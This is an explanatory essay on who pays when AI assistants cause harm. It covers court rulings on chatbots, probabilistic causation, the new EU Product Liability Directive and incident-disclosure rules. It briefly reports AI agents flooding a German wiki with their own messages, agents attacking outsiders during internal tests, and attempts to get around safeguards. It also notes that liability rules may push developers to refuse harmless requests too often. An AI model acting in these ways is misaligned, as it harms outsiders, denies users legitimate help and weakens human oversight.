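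The case for making developers pay regardless of fault is that they can measure and reduce the risk, and can spread the cost. If a model handles ten million requests a month and ten people each lose $50,000, the losses come to five cents per request. If the developer doesn't pay, those ten people bear the losses themselves, though they could do little to prevent them. But developers don't have to compensate people whose harmless requests they refuse, so making them pay for every harmful answer may lead them to refuse too much.

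### Rulings about chatbots

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. He argued that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. A Georgia court rejected this argument in May 2025, saying it would put OpenAI at fault simply for operating ChatGPT, which is not the test for negligence. The court also ruled against Walters on other grounds, including that the journalist hadn't believed the statement, so the case is a limited guide to how courts would rule if someone had been badly hurt.

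A Canadian tribunal had reached a different result in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay the customer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Another American case tested whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies later agreed to settle, so the court won't decide what caused the death.

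In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and so did several private plaintiffs (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and harmed other people's mental health. OpenAI can contest these allegations. Several US senators from both parties want developers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

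### Proving the cause when only probabilities are known

In American and English civil courts, a claimant usually has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had acted properly. In Hotson v East Berkshire, an English case from 1987, a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for five days. Even with prompt treatment, he would have had a 75% chance of a permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him 25% of the damages for the disability, but the House of Lords awarded nothing for it, because it would probably have happened anyway.

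Suppose an update raises the risk of a harmful answer from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million, and 15 people a month now receive one. At least five of them would not have received one without the update. But if nothing distinguishes the 15 from each other, each can show only a one-in-three chance of being among those five, so all 15 would lose a lawsuit that required them to prove the update more likely than not caused their harmful answer. If the update had tripled the risk instead, 30 people a month would receive harmful answers, at least 20 of them because of the update. Each could then show at least a two-in-three chance, so all 30 could win, including up to ten who would have received a harmful answer anyway. Courts have applied similar reasoning to toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease.

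Awarding each person damages in proportion to the probability would avoid this jump. With the smaller increase, each of the 15 would receive a third of their losses, and the developer would pay for five harms in total. Courts have done something like this in exceptional cases. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of women who had developed cancer because their mothers took a certain drug during pregnancy. The women couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

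A claimant also has to show that the harmful answer led to the injury. Someone who followed dangerous instructions might have found them elsewhere, and a person in crisis might have come to harm without the conversation. Replaying the request can help a court estimate how likely the model was to give that answer, but it can't show what the person would have done without the answer.

### What changes in Europe on December 9

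EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. According to Covington (2025), the main changes are that the rules now clearly cover software, including AI, and that people can claim for psychological harm. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the product must be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court will therefore have to decide whether people are entitled to expect an assistant that never gives a harmful answer, or only one that very rarely does.

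Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* points to new rights to see the defendant's evidence and new presumptions about defects and causes. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a court may presume a defect, a causal link or both in cases such as these:

- Technical complexity makes the point unduly difficult to prove, and the claimant has shown that it is likely.
- The claimant has proved the defect, and the damage is typical of such a defect.
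- The defendant doesn't hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

The first could help someone who can't explain how a model produced a particular answer. The last gives developers a reason to keep the full input, the model version and the filter's decision for each exchange. The directive also keeps a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer whose tests predicted ten harmful answers a month would have trouble using it.

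The rules have large gaps. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. The new rules cover only products put on the market after December 9, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though a substantial update after that date may bring an older product under them. An assistant launched in March 2026 could be covered if its developer retrains it after that date. Faegre Drinker (2026) found that in June many countries were making little progress toward adopting the directive.

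The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) is harder to apply to agents that attack outsiders during internal tests, because their developers may not have put them on the market. Victims may have to bring claims based on fault or contract under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who works on the issue, discuss the gaps this left. Lawmakers disagree about reviving the proposal. One Green member told colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

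### What developers have to disclose

The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
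| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm and the chain of events, as far as the company knows them. The root cause analysis, which can wait for a later report, must describe the inputs, the outputs, what contributed to those outputs, and any mitigations that failed or that someone got around. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. The extra time is sensible, since Anthropic had to withdraw the explanation it published a week after starting its search. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to hide uncertain cases.

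It is less clear which incidents must be reported. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves the criteria open. OpenAI, which has signed the code, later confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki with their own messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says this does not fit cleanly into either the category for security breaches or the one for serious harm. Most of the assistant's ten harmful answers a month would probably not need a report unless someone was seriously hurt.

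On September 16, 2026, OpenAI set targets for how quickly it tells the public about safety incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organizations, can take longer. OpenAI says it favors disclosure even when an incident's importance is uncertain, and that the industry has no common standard. The targets don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. The earliest of the six incidents disclosed that day happened in October 2025.

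Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The total included failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some incidents came from tests meant to provoke misbehavior. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a 5% rate over 500,000 runs would give 25,000 incidents. To judge whether the total is alarming, outsiders would need to know how many runs there were, how severe each incident was and how many incidents occurred in ordinary use.

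US law may not yet require anyone to publish those figures. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like OpenAI's. Johnston called for expanding those laws because voluntary disclosure has limits.
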